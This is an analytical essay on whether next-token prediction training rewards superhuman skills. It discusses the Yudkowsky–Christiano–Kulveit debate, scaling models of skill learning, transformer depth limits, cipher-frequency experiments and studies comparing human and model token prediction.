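Producing a plausible example can be easy even when predicting the actual one is hard. Yudkowsky compares prediction with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network could produce flawless pairs of a hash and the text it came from by choosing a phrase, computing its hash, and printing the hash first. A reader in the same discussion explains why training on prediction would not lead a model to do this.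 The phrase is already fixed by the page, so a model that chose its own phrase and predicted the first character of that phrase's hash would nearly always be wrong, and the log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Suppose the hash has 64 characters, each one of 16 possibilities, and the page's author was equally likely to have used any of $2^{40}$ phrases, about a trillion. The first ten characters are close to random even for a perfect predictor, because $16^{10} = 2^{40}$. After about ten, only one or a few of the phrases still fit, so a predictor with unlimited computation could work out the rest of the hash and then the phrase. A predictor that can't search a trillion phrases does best by giving each possible character a probability of $1/16$ throughout the hash and then guessing a plausible phrase. Text sampled from that model would be a random string followed by an unrelated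 phrase. A short program could produce a matching pair by choosing a phrase first and then hashing it, although the model may be predicting as well as its computing power allows.

Paul Christiano, who did early work at OpenAI on training models with human preferences, pointed out that the comparison with GANs applies only when the generator can choose the whole example. If it has to continue a given text so that the result looks real, its task is at least as hard as prediction. A predictor that cannot reverse the hash can spread its probability over many phrases, but the generator has to produce a single one.

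### Words that the world decides

The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in the experiment, whether or not the scientists expected it. News stories also report events that their writers may not have foreseen. A reporter needs no engineering skill to write "the bridge collapsed on Tuesday" after the collapse, but giving those words a suitable probability beforehand might take a great deal of it.

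*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 essay, borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors are recording cases of a new disease that none of them understands. One doctor writes that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A weak model predicts "fever" because the word often occurs near "cough". The essay argues that to keep improving, a model would eventually have to form something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had.

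This resembles the retina photographs, whose labels also came from factual records. But it doesn't follow that such a model could predict which medicine will help, as the essay goes on to claim. If doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, a model that accurately predicts case histories will predict bad outcomes after that drug, even if the drug works. Predicting the records well would amount to knowing what a drug would do only if they contained enough detail, or enough controlled trials, to separate the drug's effect from the doctors' choices about whom to treat.

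Cleo Nardo had similarly argued in an earlier forum post that a predictor of human text may need to model more than the humans, because people also copy down things they could not have come up with themselves. For example, the internet contains many games that the chess program Stockfish has played against copies of itself. A person may have posted them, but Stockfish generated the moves, so a predictor could lower its loss by learning to play chess at Stockfish's level. Nardo suggests thinking of web text as something the whole universe wrote, with people as the parts that touch the keyboard. Nardo does not claim that any real network could learn superhuman chess this way, only that the human origin of the text does not rule it out.

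Stockfish games are stronger evidence for the argument than prime factors are. Stockfish plays better than every human and runs on an ordinary computer, so the skill needed to predict its moves is certainly attainable. But that skill is in the text because people had already built a machine that has it.

If the training text contained only human games, perfect prediction would require something different. The commenter titotal argues that a model predicting Magnus Carlsen's moves would need a brilliant understanding of chess, but would be learning to play like Carlsen and would still lose badly to Stockfish. Shlomi replied that many records name the winner before listing the moves, so anyone could get superhuman play by starting the text with a statement that White wins. This seems too optimistic. Suppose that White has an even chance of winning from some position, and that people play a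 certain strong move there 10% of the time, after which White wins 60% of the time. Knowing that White won raises the probability of that move only to $0.1 \times 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.12$. A perfect predictor given that statement would produce games like the ones White won, and most of those are ordinary human games.

There is also a limit to what any amount of intelligence could predict about the world. As another reader of the essay noted, a model asked to write a new scientific paper can't supply the results of an experiment unless they follow from information it already has. Otherwise, the remaining uncertainty is part of the entropy term. A perfect predictor of news would be an excellent forecaster, with probabilities as good as the earlier text allows, but it would often fail to predict what happened.

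### Edited text and particular authors

A language model passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers to predict each token, so it has limited computation for each prediction, however long the writer took over the sentence. Yudkowsky put the number of serial steps for GPT-4 at 200, "or however many layers it's got". His example is a rap battle that takes a person an hour to write and that the model would ideally predict on the fly. Several readers objected that some people can improvise rap battles. Computer code is a better example, because a programmer may spend days testing and rewriting a program and then publish only the final version, which the model has to predict without writing any drafts.

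One commenter thought that GPT-4's ability to write correct code in a single attempt was already superhuman in this sense. Another replied that it also wrote plenty of wrong code, and that computers have always been far better than people at some tasks. Predicting a finished program is also easier than it may appear, because the model sees every earlier line, and those lines reveal much of the design. The hard tokens are the first to reflect work the programmer did out of sight, such as a number near the top of the file that makes sense only given a function further down. To predict such tokens, the model must quickly work out what the programmer could work out given time.

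What a predictor must do depends on who wrote the text. In the homework example, it might need to do a sum correctly and then apply a student's usual mistake. Yudkowsky generalises from cases like this, arguing that models are trained to predict human errors, which is not the same as making them. He compares such a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes they will make and then performs them, without necessarily being prone to those mistakes herself.

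Yudkowsky's most extreme example is someone who, when asked for random words, says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagines a mind that has heard the first three words, and perhaps read everything the speaker ever posted on social media, and assigns a 20% probability to "mongo". Such a mind could play the speaker very well without being limited to the speaker's intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks working out who is talking in that much detail would be harder than saying the word.

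But greater intelligence may not be enough to reach 20%. The speaker's choice presumably depends partly on habits, such as a liking for certain sounds, and partly on events in the brain that leave no trace in the speaker's writing. A perfect predictor could use the habits, but if most of the choice comes from the untraceable events, the true probability of "mongo" given the text may be one in a million, and a model that assigned it 20% would be predicting badly. The example shows that identifying a writer can be harder than being one, but the 20% figure assumes that nearly all of the apparent randomness is really habit.

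Random text also shows that perfect prediction must mean predicting new text. A reader in the same discussion expected a model to memorise a random sequence that occurs several times in its training data. A model with enough storage could predict every page it had already seen without any of the skills in these examples.

### What a hard objective implies about the learner

Yudkowsky ends the essay with the stronger claim that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being an actual human, which he calls "naked mathematical truth." He infers that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. In a comment on the essay, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that predicting internet text does not imply a cap at human intelligence, but thought parts of the reasoning were confused or wrong.

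Kulveit's main objection is that human brains also make predictions, about signals from the senses, and that without limits on time and computation this task is as general and as hard as predicting text. Astral Codex Ten describes the theory behind this, predictive coding, according to which the brain learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of sense data and adjusting its connections to whatever would have predicted it best. This closely resembles next-token prediction, though not exactly. Predicting the eye's signals perfectly would require understanding everything that could ever come into view. Kulveit gives the example of a friend who analysed data from the particle collider where physicists found the Higgs boson, a job that requires a human brain to model huge numbers of particle collisions.

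A comparison of the two tasks therefore has to state how well the learner must do at each. Predicting the eye's signals well enough to get through the day is clearly easier than predicting text almost perfectly, but it is hard to say whether it is easier than predicting text as well as GPT-4 did. People and GPT-4 would each have failed at the other's task. Failing at a task that something else can do doesn't show lower general ability, since a phone can store a 50,000-digit number and a person can't.

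One reader defended the distinction between the tasks by describing five minutes spent in a quiet room, mostly thinking about how to answer Kulveit. The reader predicted their own sensory input pretty well in that time, and even more easily with their eyes closed. People can choose surroundings that are easy to predict, whereas a model in pretraining has to predict whatever text comes next. This difference is real, but it concerns the conditions of training and doesn't show which task is harder.

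Kulveit's other objection matters more for premise 1, because it distinguishes how hard an objective is from what a learner gains by pursuing it. He invited a reader to prove within five minutes, for a million dollars, that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. The task is extremely hard and the reward is large, but the offer doesn't make anyone smarter. A real learner has limited computation and has to use it where each unit reduces errors most, so using it on made-up words or on breaking hashes would be wasteful. Kulveit thinks the most efficient way to predict a person's systematic mistakes is often to run through the process that leads to them, which would make the model more like that person.

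Christiano made the same point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, and in that sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Yet a program that wins a third of its games may just be guessing. The difficulty of perfect play doesn't show how capable the program is, because the program is nowhere near perfect play. Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's loss on text was probably much easier than matching people at the task people face.

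Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task", and had not meant to rank everything a brain could be said to be doing. He was answering people who think that training on human text cannot make a model smarter than the text, because imitating humans would never require abilities that humans lack. Kulveit agreed that their argument fails, and his only remaining objection was to the comparison of tasks. In later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one participant defended the essay by saying its point holds for practically all tasks, including playing chess and calculating the digits of pi, none of which is capped at human ability. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this.

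On that reading the essay is correct, and Kulveit's criticism does not refute it. Kulveit agrees with the essay that the prediction loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, and that how much a real model improves depends on its data, architecture and computation. But the comparison with pi shows that the claim is modest, and the claim does not make premise 2 more likely. How much a model could reduce its loss on the text that requires these skills is a separate question.

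### Predictors, simulators and the use of a skill elsewhere

Yudkowsky ends his essay by saying that GPTs are predictors, not imitators or simulators. One reviewer complained that the essay supports only a claim about the training task, not the title's claim about what the trained network is. Both "predictor" and "simulator" can apply to the same model. "Predictor" accurately describes the training task. "Simulator" comes from *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, and describes what happens during sampling, when a conversation or story unfolds according to the patterns the model has learned. Nardo made a similar distinction between the network itself, which performs one fixed computation for each token, and the network running in a sampling loop, which can perform much longer computations by writing down intermediate results.

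Calling a language model an "imitator" is mainly useful for guessing what it will write. A biologist in the discussion defended the description for this use, arguing that a model will probably get an algorithm wrong if it is unlike anything on the internet. Another reader replied that anyone who relies on this description won't expect superhuman abilities even where they exist. Neither description explains how the network arrives at its predictions.

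Christiano addressed that question in his comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy, asking whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *via* predicting it. For example, someone who wants to know how a news story will turn out could have the model predict the outcome directly, or have it predict the reasoning of a person working it out step by step. If the written reasoning leads to better answers, then a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying useful human steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the model for the same reason they do for people. In 2023 Christiano thought each approach was better in some ways. A model contains much knowledge about news stories that no person has, but for most economically important tasks, having the model imitate human steps seemed to him the most useful way to apply that knowledge.

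The difference affects whether finetuning could put a skill to another use. If the network has formed an accurate theory of the new disease to predict the case notes, it contains knowledge that no doctor has, and that knowledge exists before the model writes anything. Finetuning might connect it to another output, such as a warning about which patients will get worse. The 2020 answer referred to this kind of hidden skill.

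If the model instead answers medical questions by writing what a doctor would write while thinking, its ability comes from steps that doctors already take. It might still outperform them by taking more of those steps, making fewer mistakes and drawing on knowledge from more specialities. But it has no superhuman theory for finetuning to uncover. Prompting it to write out its reasoning also brings out most of the ability, and finetuning would have to improve the model by making it reason longer or choose its steps better.

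Christiano thought it clear that a model that predicted text perfectly would be intelligent in order to predict people, and would gain almost nothing from copying the steps in their thinking except a little extra computation. But he expected AI to transform the world well before models came near perfect prediction, so whether thinking developed for prediction or thinking copied from people mattered more would remain an empirical question. Kulveit was similarly unsure whether GPT-4 had worked out clever algorithms because they help predict text or had picked them up from human writing, which implicitly contains them. He expected a mixture of both.

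## How much of that skill training actually rewards

Developers train a network of fixed size on a fixed amount of text, so it never becomes a perfect predictor. Whether it learns a skill that perfect prediction would require depends on how much the skill lowers its loss and how hard the skill is for that network to learn.

### Avoidable loss and apparent randomness

Since no skill can reduce the entropy of the text, training rewards a skill only for what it takes off the model's excess loss. Some of that excess is out of reach in practice too. Let $H$ be the entropy per token and $L_C$ the lowest loss that any network could reach with computing budget $C$. A model with loss $L$ then has

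$$L = H + (L_C - H) + (L - L_C)$$

Better training on the same budget can shrink only the last bracket. The middle bracket covers text that is predictable in principle but would take too much computation to predict, such as the prime factors of a very long number.

Text can be far harder to predict in a realistic amount of time than its entropy implies. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about pseudorandom generators, which are short programs that stretch a random seed into a long string that no practical test can tell from coin flips. Suppose a web page contains a million bits generated from a 256-bit seed. Its entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the rest. Yet if such generators exist, as cryptographers believe, a predictor with realistic computing time can do hardly better than guess at all million bits. Training on such a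 page therefore teaches a network almost nothing except to give each bit a 50% probability.

A language model's measured loss doesn't show how much of its error comes from unpredictable text and how much from skills it lacks. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that Pythia, a family of openly published language models, had almost no loss on most tokens, while tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits made up most of the average. One of those high-loss tokens might be a surname that nobody could have guessed, and another the result of a sum that the model couldn't do.

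### Frequency times bits

How much a skill lowers the average loss is easy to write down. If it helps on a share $f$ of all tokens and saves $b$ bits on each of them, it lowers the loss by

$$\Delta L = f \times b$$

In the hash example, suppose that once in every billion tokens a page gives a hash followed by the random 64-bit text it came from. A model that could reverse the hash would lower its loss by 64 bits each time, which averages out to $64 / 10^9 = 6.4 \times 10^{-8}$ bits per token. Learning a common pattern of punctuation or phrasing might lower the loss by 0.01 bits per token on average, about 160,000 times as much. Since training adjusts the parameters according to the loss averaged over large batches of text, the common pattern influences them roughly that much more.

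This calculation leaves out that training changes a network in small steps, each of which lowers the loss a little, and that a half-finished method for reversing a hash doesn't lower the loss at all. Training therefore has no gradual path to a complete method.

The calculation also ignores how much of a network's capacity a skill takes up. Suppose the birthplace of a minor poet comes up once in ten billion tokens, and knowing it saves 10 bits. The average saving is $10^{-9}$ bits per token, 64 times smaller than for the hash, but large models do learn facts about that obscure. A fact takes up little room in a network, whereas no known method of reversing a good hash would fit in any network. The number of examples a model sees also depends on the size of the training run. Something that happens once in a billion tokens happens 10,000 times in ten trillion, which may be plenty for a skill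 that is easy to learn.

### Learning skills in order of use

Michaud and colleagues built a model of training around this idea. They assume that knowledge and skill come in separate units, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequencies with which quanta help follow a power law. If $p_k$ is the chance that the $k$-th most used quantum helps on a randomly chosen token, then

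$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

for some positive number $\alpha$. Suppose also that each quantum saves the same number of bits wherever it applies. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta still pays for all the others, so its loss above the floor is

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is another power law, and it resembles the smooth decline in loss that researchers observe as models get larger. The network learns each quantum suddenly, but there are so many quanta that the average loss falls smoothly.

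Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs at least $\tau$ examples of a quantum to learn it. In $D$ tokens of text, quantum $k$ helps about $D p_k$ times, so the rarest learnable quantum has a frequency of $\tau / D$. Ten times as much text therefore lets the network learn skills that are ten times rarer. The extra text has to be new, however. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same argument to developers running out of text, and points out that repeated passes over one collection don't create new rare skills.

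Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the decline in Pythia's loss with model size, which in their model equals $\alpha$. With that value, ten times as much text would let a network learn about eight times as many quanta but lower its excess loss by only 16%. So a small drop in average loss could come with many new specialist skills. The formula also implies that a network with the million most used quanta would still have about 30% of its original excess loss, because the rarer skills add up to a lot even though each one barely affects the average.

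In this model, a network learns skills in order of how often they help, regardless of how hard people find them, so nothing makes learning stop at human ability. An expert skill that few texts call for will come late, and a superhuman skill will come at the same point as any other skill of equal frequency. This conclusion assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. That assumption is the weakest part of the model for this purpose, because a theory of protein folding surely takes up more of a network than the name of a river.

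The evidence for the model is mixed. Michaud and colleagues first tested it on artificial data designed to suit it. The data had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a small network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly as predicted.

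For real text, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways. If each group reflects one quantum, group sizes should follow a power law with a slope of about −1.08. They measured −1.24 and estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This is a loose match, and the test covered only tokens that a very small model already predicted well, so it is weak evidence about expert skills. They also found that the loss on most tokens drops at several model sizes instead of just one, and they concede that learning may be smooth.

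Later work supports the role of frequency more than the details of the quanta model. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added examples of an unusual task to the pretraining text of OLMo, another open model family, at controlled frequencies. Wider networks learned the task at lower frequencies than narrow ones. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quanta model with a "domino" model, in which a network learns one skill after another at a steady rate. The quanta model predicts that loss falls faster with parameters than with training steps, while the domino model predicts equal rates, which seems closer to published results.

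The quanta model also treats skills as independent, and they probably aren't. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research on language models saved at intervals during training, which found that the models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. An expert skill such as calculating a drug dose for a premature baby is rare in web text, but the multiplication, unit conversion and facts about body weight it requires are not. A network that already has those parts may need only a few examples to combine them.

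### Long calculations in a single pass

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, process each token through a fixed number of layers. A skill can be common and valuable and still require more steps than those layers allow. Consider five cups in a row with a ball under one of them, followed by a long list of swaps, such as first and third, then second and fifth. A person can find where the ball ends up by following it with a finger, one swap at a time. A transformer that has to answer right after the list ends can't do this, because the list may be much longer than its stack of layers.

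*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews what mathematicians have proved about this limit. Transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, even if the circuits get wider as the inputs get longer. Tracking the cups is outside this class if, as most computer scientists believe, TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up. Under similar assumptions, so is deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets. If these assumptions hold, no choice of parameters, and so no amount of training text, would let a transformer that answers immediately solve either problem for inputs of every length.

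But these results concern inputs of unlimited length, and web pages are finite. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers can solve the map problem if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A fixed number of extra layers then doubles the length of input a network can handle. A network with a hundred layers might therefore handle most of the chains of reasoning in ordinary text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, describes linking such theorems to the behaviour of trained models as a central remaining challenge.

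Experiments show that chained steps are difficult, but they don't isolate the reason. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 result for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, whose success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each further operation in a chain of simple text manipulations. At that rate, five more operations would cut the success rate by a factor of between 32 and 243. This is consistent with a limit on serial computation, but the same decline would occur if the model had a 40% chance of getting each operation right.

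A model can get around the limit by writing out its intermediate steps, since every token it writes becomes an input to the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps for an input of length $n$. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to $n$, the model can track the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of $n$, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that also grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The proofs use a slightly idealised transformer and show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

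In ordinary pretraining, the model predicts existing text and doesn't write any of its own. If an author gives only the final result of a long calculation, the model has to reach it with what its layers can compute from the preceding text, but if the author shows the working, training rewards the model for predicting each line separately. Pretraining therefore teaches long calculations mainly as series of short steps that people wrote down. A model that later writes such steps itself can string together more of them than any author did.

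Developers could change this arrangement. *RLP* (2025) proposes a form of pretraining in which the model writes out reasoning before it predicts the next token, and earns a reward based on how much the reasoning improves the prediction. The paper reports better results than ordinary pretraining with the same amount of computation. A model trained this way could in principle earn rewards for long calculations that no author wrote out.

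### Common and rare versions of one task

If training rewards skills by how often they help, a model should do worse on a rare task than on an equally difficult common one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). One of their tasks was to decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts, but some shifts are more common than others. The three most common in C4, a large collection of web text, were 13, which people use to hide spoilers on internet forums; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 1, the obvious choice for a textbook example.

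McCoy and colleagues told the models which shift to undo and gave them an example. A person who could undo shifts of 1 and 3 would have no trouble with 2, but GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and only 2% with a shift of 2. GPT-4 got at least half right for each of the three common shifts and less than 3% right for any other.

Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 was better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. It translated 39% of sentences correctly into Pig Latin, a children's word game that adds "-ay" to words, but only 13% into a version McCoy and colleagues invented that uses "-uv" instead. Frequency in C4 doesn't explain every result. A shift of 13 is by far the most common there, but GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of 1 or 3, possibly because OpenAI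 trained it on a different mixture of text.

GPT-4 seems to have learned a few ciphers separately instead of the general procedure for all of them. The frequency calculation suggests why. Once a network can undo the three common shifts, the general procedure saves bits only on the other 22, which hardly ever occur. Training rewards a general skill only for the improvement it makes over the shortcuts the network already has.

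These results no longer describe what models can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave o1 some of the same tests, and it scored about equally on the common and rare versions of each task. The difference returned when they made the tasks harder. When all the words began with the same letter, o1 was better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters. It also still did better when the answer was more probable text, decoding 92% of the most probable sentences in the cipher test and 47% of the least probable.

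*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports a related test on single seven-letter words, with all 25 shifts equally represented and the models asked to work step by step. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, decoded 44% of the words. GPT-4o decoded about 80%, and o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, decoded 98% at its highest effort setting. Single words are easier than sentences, so these scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's. But because o3-mini decoded nearly every word across all the shifts, how common a shift is could have had little effect on its accuracy.

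A skill that pretraining barely rewards may still be easy to draw out afterwards. Decoding a shift cipher with an unusual shift takes only counting and the order of the alphabet, both of which are common in text. GPT-4 couldn't carry out the whole procedure in a single pass, but writing out the steps lets a model work one letter at a time.

### Skills that many kinds of text reward

The frequency calculation looks much better for general skills if nothing cheaper can replace them. A skill that helps with many kinds of text earns the sum of its savings on all of them:

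$$\Delta L = \sum_i f_i\, b_i$$

where $f_i$ is now the share of all tokens that belong to text of kind $i$ and call for the skill, and $b_i$ is the number of bits saved on each. Inferring an unstated cause helps to predict detective stories, medical case notes, bug reports and arguments between neighbours. No one of these needs to be common. Shift ciphers were an unfavourable case, because three special cases covered nearly all the examples, whereas no short list of special cases covers the reasons why people do things.

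Recognising what sort of person is writing is another widely useful skill. If a better guess at a writer's profession and native language saves just 0.001 bits on an average token, that is still more than 15,000 times what the model could gain by reversing the hash. Training will keep rewarding improvements in this skill well after the model surpasses people, because people rarely need to identify strangers from a paragraph of text, while the model's loss depends on it almost everywhere.

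### Learning more than the source contains

Finzi and colleagues argue that a predictor with limited computation can learn more structure from data than the process that made the data contains. They define a quantity to measure this. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, take the program $P^*$ that minimises its own length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data $X$ using its predictions:

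$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\Big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

The length of $P^*$ is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure worth learning for a learner with that much time. The remaining bits count as random for that learner. The million pseudorandom bits have almost no epiplexity, since the best practical program just gives each bit a 50% chance of being 1.

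One of their experiments uses sequences built from eight different symbols. A program makes up a table of the chances that each symbol will follow each of the others, then generates 512 symbols by looking up those chances. It prints the table with the entries for some symbols missing, followed by the sequence. A predictor can also look up the chances for symbols whose entries are still in the table, but for the rest it has to estimate them from what has followed those symbols so far.

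The transformers that Finzi and colleagues trained on these sequences first learned to use the table and later learned to estimate the missing entries. Their final loss matched the lowest achievable by doing both. They had learned a method of statistical inference that is not in the program that generated their data. The measured epiplexity was higher when the table was incomplete than when it was complete or absent.

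This refutes a general form of the claim that a model can't learn more than its source contains. It is still far from superhuman skill, because the source was a very simple program and any patient person could keep count of the symbols. When the source is people, they can already make inferences of this kind. Finzi and colleagues repeat Sutskever's example of a detective story whose last page names the murderer. A model has to work out the name from the clues, but some of the story's readers can do that too.

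Another of their experiments tested whether such structure is useful elsewhere. They trained networks on chess games, with either the moves or the final position given first. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and the networks trained that way had a higher loss. After finetuning, however, they were more accurate at judging which side was ahead and equally good at chess puzzles. The networks apparently learned more about the board from the harder prediction task. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, which isn't guaranteed to help with any particular task.

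### Which superhuman skills pretraining plausibly rewards

Pooled knowledge is the easiest case, since each fact takes little capacity to store. Recognising authors is a better candidate for a skill that people lack altogether, because it helps predict almost any text and people rarely practise it. Training also rewards inference from incomplete evidence across many subjects. A model could well become faster and better calibrated at this than most people, but it is much less certain how far it would surpass the best experts.

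Pretraining gives little or no reward for reversing hashes, for long calculations whose steps nobody wrote down, or for a specialised skill that helps predict only a handful of documents and has nothing in common with the skills the others require. It also gives no direct reward for being right where writers are wrong, or for a better proof or treatment than any in the text. A model might become able to produce such answers as a by-product of learning other skills, but producing them would not lower its loss.

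The theory of a new disease that doctors don't understand falls somewhere between these groups. Suppose 10,000 case notes of 1,000 tokens each make up a millionth of a ten-trillion-token collection. If the right theory saved 0.05 bits on each of their tokens, the average saving across the collection would be $5 \times 10^{-8}$ bits per token, slightly less than that from reversing the hash. But a partly correct theory would save some of those bits, and training would already have rewarded most of the medical reasoning it needs, because that reasoning helps predict other pages. A network could plausibly learn such a theory if the missing piece were small, but probably would not if the theory required a long chain of new ideas.

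## Where trained predictors already exceed people

If pretraining gives models superhuman skill at anything, it is most likely to be next-token prediction, the task it trains them on. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with several base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, and found that the models predicted better. Newer models predict text better still, so the gap has presumably widened.

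### Guessing the next token

Sixty people took part in the first test. Some were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and others came from a Facebook group. A website showed each player a random passage from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. The player guessed the next token, saw the correct one, and then guessed the token after that.

The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right on average. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same collection, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, did better than every player. Practice helped little. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

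One objection is that people don't think in tokens, which often break words in odd places. Shlegeris and colleagues had already left out the 6.3% of questions whose answers players could not enter, such as a line break. When they also restricted the comparison to tokens that are whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of this came from removing unfamiliar tokens, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models with wide knowledge may predict better than people.

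Any memorisation of the test pages probably made little difference to the models' accuracy. On the Pile, another large text collection, three of the models were almost exactly as accurate on new passages as on passages from their training data.

### Estimating human perplexity

A model's training loss depends on the probability it gave to the true token, not on whether its top guess was right. This loss is hard to measure for people because nobody can write down probabilities for all 50,000 or so tokens that GPT-2 uses, and asking a person for the probability of the true token would give away the answer.

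In the second test, players therefore compared two candidate tokens after reading the start of a web page. One was the token that came next on the page, and GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, had generated the other. Players chose one of eleven probabilities for which token was real, from 99% for the first to 99% for the second. Fifty-four people took part, and those who finished a full set of questions supplied 1,640 comparisons.

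Let $r(x, y)$ be how many times likelier a person finds token $x$ than the true token $y$. Since a person's probabilities should add up to one, their probability for the true token is

$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x r(x, y)}$$

where the sum covers every possible token, including $y$ itself. Suppose there were only three. If a person thinks one alternative is twice as likely as the true token and the other half as likely, then $h(y) = 1/(1 + 2 + 0.5) \approx 0.29$, a loss of about 1.8 bits.

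With 50,000 tokens, nearly all the alternatives add almost nothing to the sum. The researchers drew about ten alternatives per prompt from GPT-2 small, which mostly proposes likely tokens, and corrected for how often it proposes each one:

$$h(y) \approx \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \frac{r(x, y)}{g(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $g(x)$ is GPT-2 small's probability for $x$, and $n$ is the number of alternatives drawn. To combine answers from different players, the researchers assumed that all players would assign the same probabilities. To stop players from improving their scores by spotting which candidate looked machine-made, they weighted the points so that, in theory, a player did best by stating honest odds, whatever the player believed about GPT-2.

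People also did worse than GPT-2 small on this measure, but the method penalizes overconfidence severely. A player who gives 99% to the wrong token implies that the true one is 99 times less likely, and a few such answers can ruin the estimate. Shlegeris and colleagues say the poor human score probably reflects bad calibration as well as bad prediction, and that some players found the scoring hard to understand. The method also flatters human scores, because drawing so few alternatives makes any predictor look better than it is, by up to half a bit in their checks. They conclude that they cannot measure human perplexity precisely but have reasonable evidence that it is high.

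They also reject a comparison, quoted by others, that puts human perplexity at 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. The human number came from asking people to rate how human various texts sounded, fitting a curve to the ratings for weak models' text, and extending the curve far beyond those ratings.

Another objection is that the contest was unfair because people haven't trained for it. A Go program is called superhuman when it beats professionals who have trained for years, but nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens, and most of the paid participants in the comparison by Shlegeris and colleagues had little practice. Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people might beat the smaller models with enough practice, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger ones. That seems right given how little five hours of practice helped, although it remains a guess. Pooling people's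 guesses doesn't obviously close the gap either. In an earlier test by Goldstein and colleagues, which they cite, an ensemble of 50 people predicted 28% of the words in a podcast transcript, while GPT-2 predicted 36%.

### Better prediction with worse writing

GPT-2 predicted tokens better than the people tested, but people wrote far more coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues attribute this to the difference between writing one continuation and assigning a probability to every possible one. Much of what improves those probabilities, such as knowing the relative frequency of two synonyms, doesn't affect whether the text makes sense.

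The average loss also hides rare but serious failures. Suppose a model does 1 bit better than a person on most tokens, but 10 bits worse on one token in every 500, where the next word depends on remembering what the argument was about. Its average is still better by nearly a bit per token. Yet text sampled from it will tend to go wrong at those points, and one contradiction can spoil a page. Later models write much better than GPT-2 did, but the same caution applies to them. A model with a lower loss than a person predicts text better on average, but it can still be much worse at the steps that matter most for some other task.

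### Surprise and rereading

A larger and more recent study compared models with people differently, by testing whether readers slow down at words to which models assign low probability. Psychologists define a word's *surprisal* as the negative log of its probability in context, which is the same as a model's loss on that word. Surprisal theory holds that surprisal accounts for how hard each word is to process.

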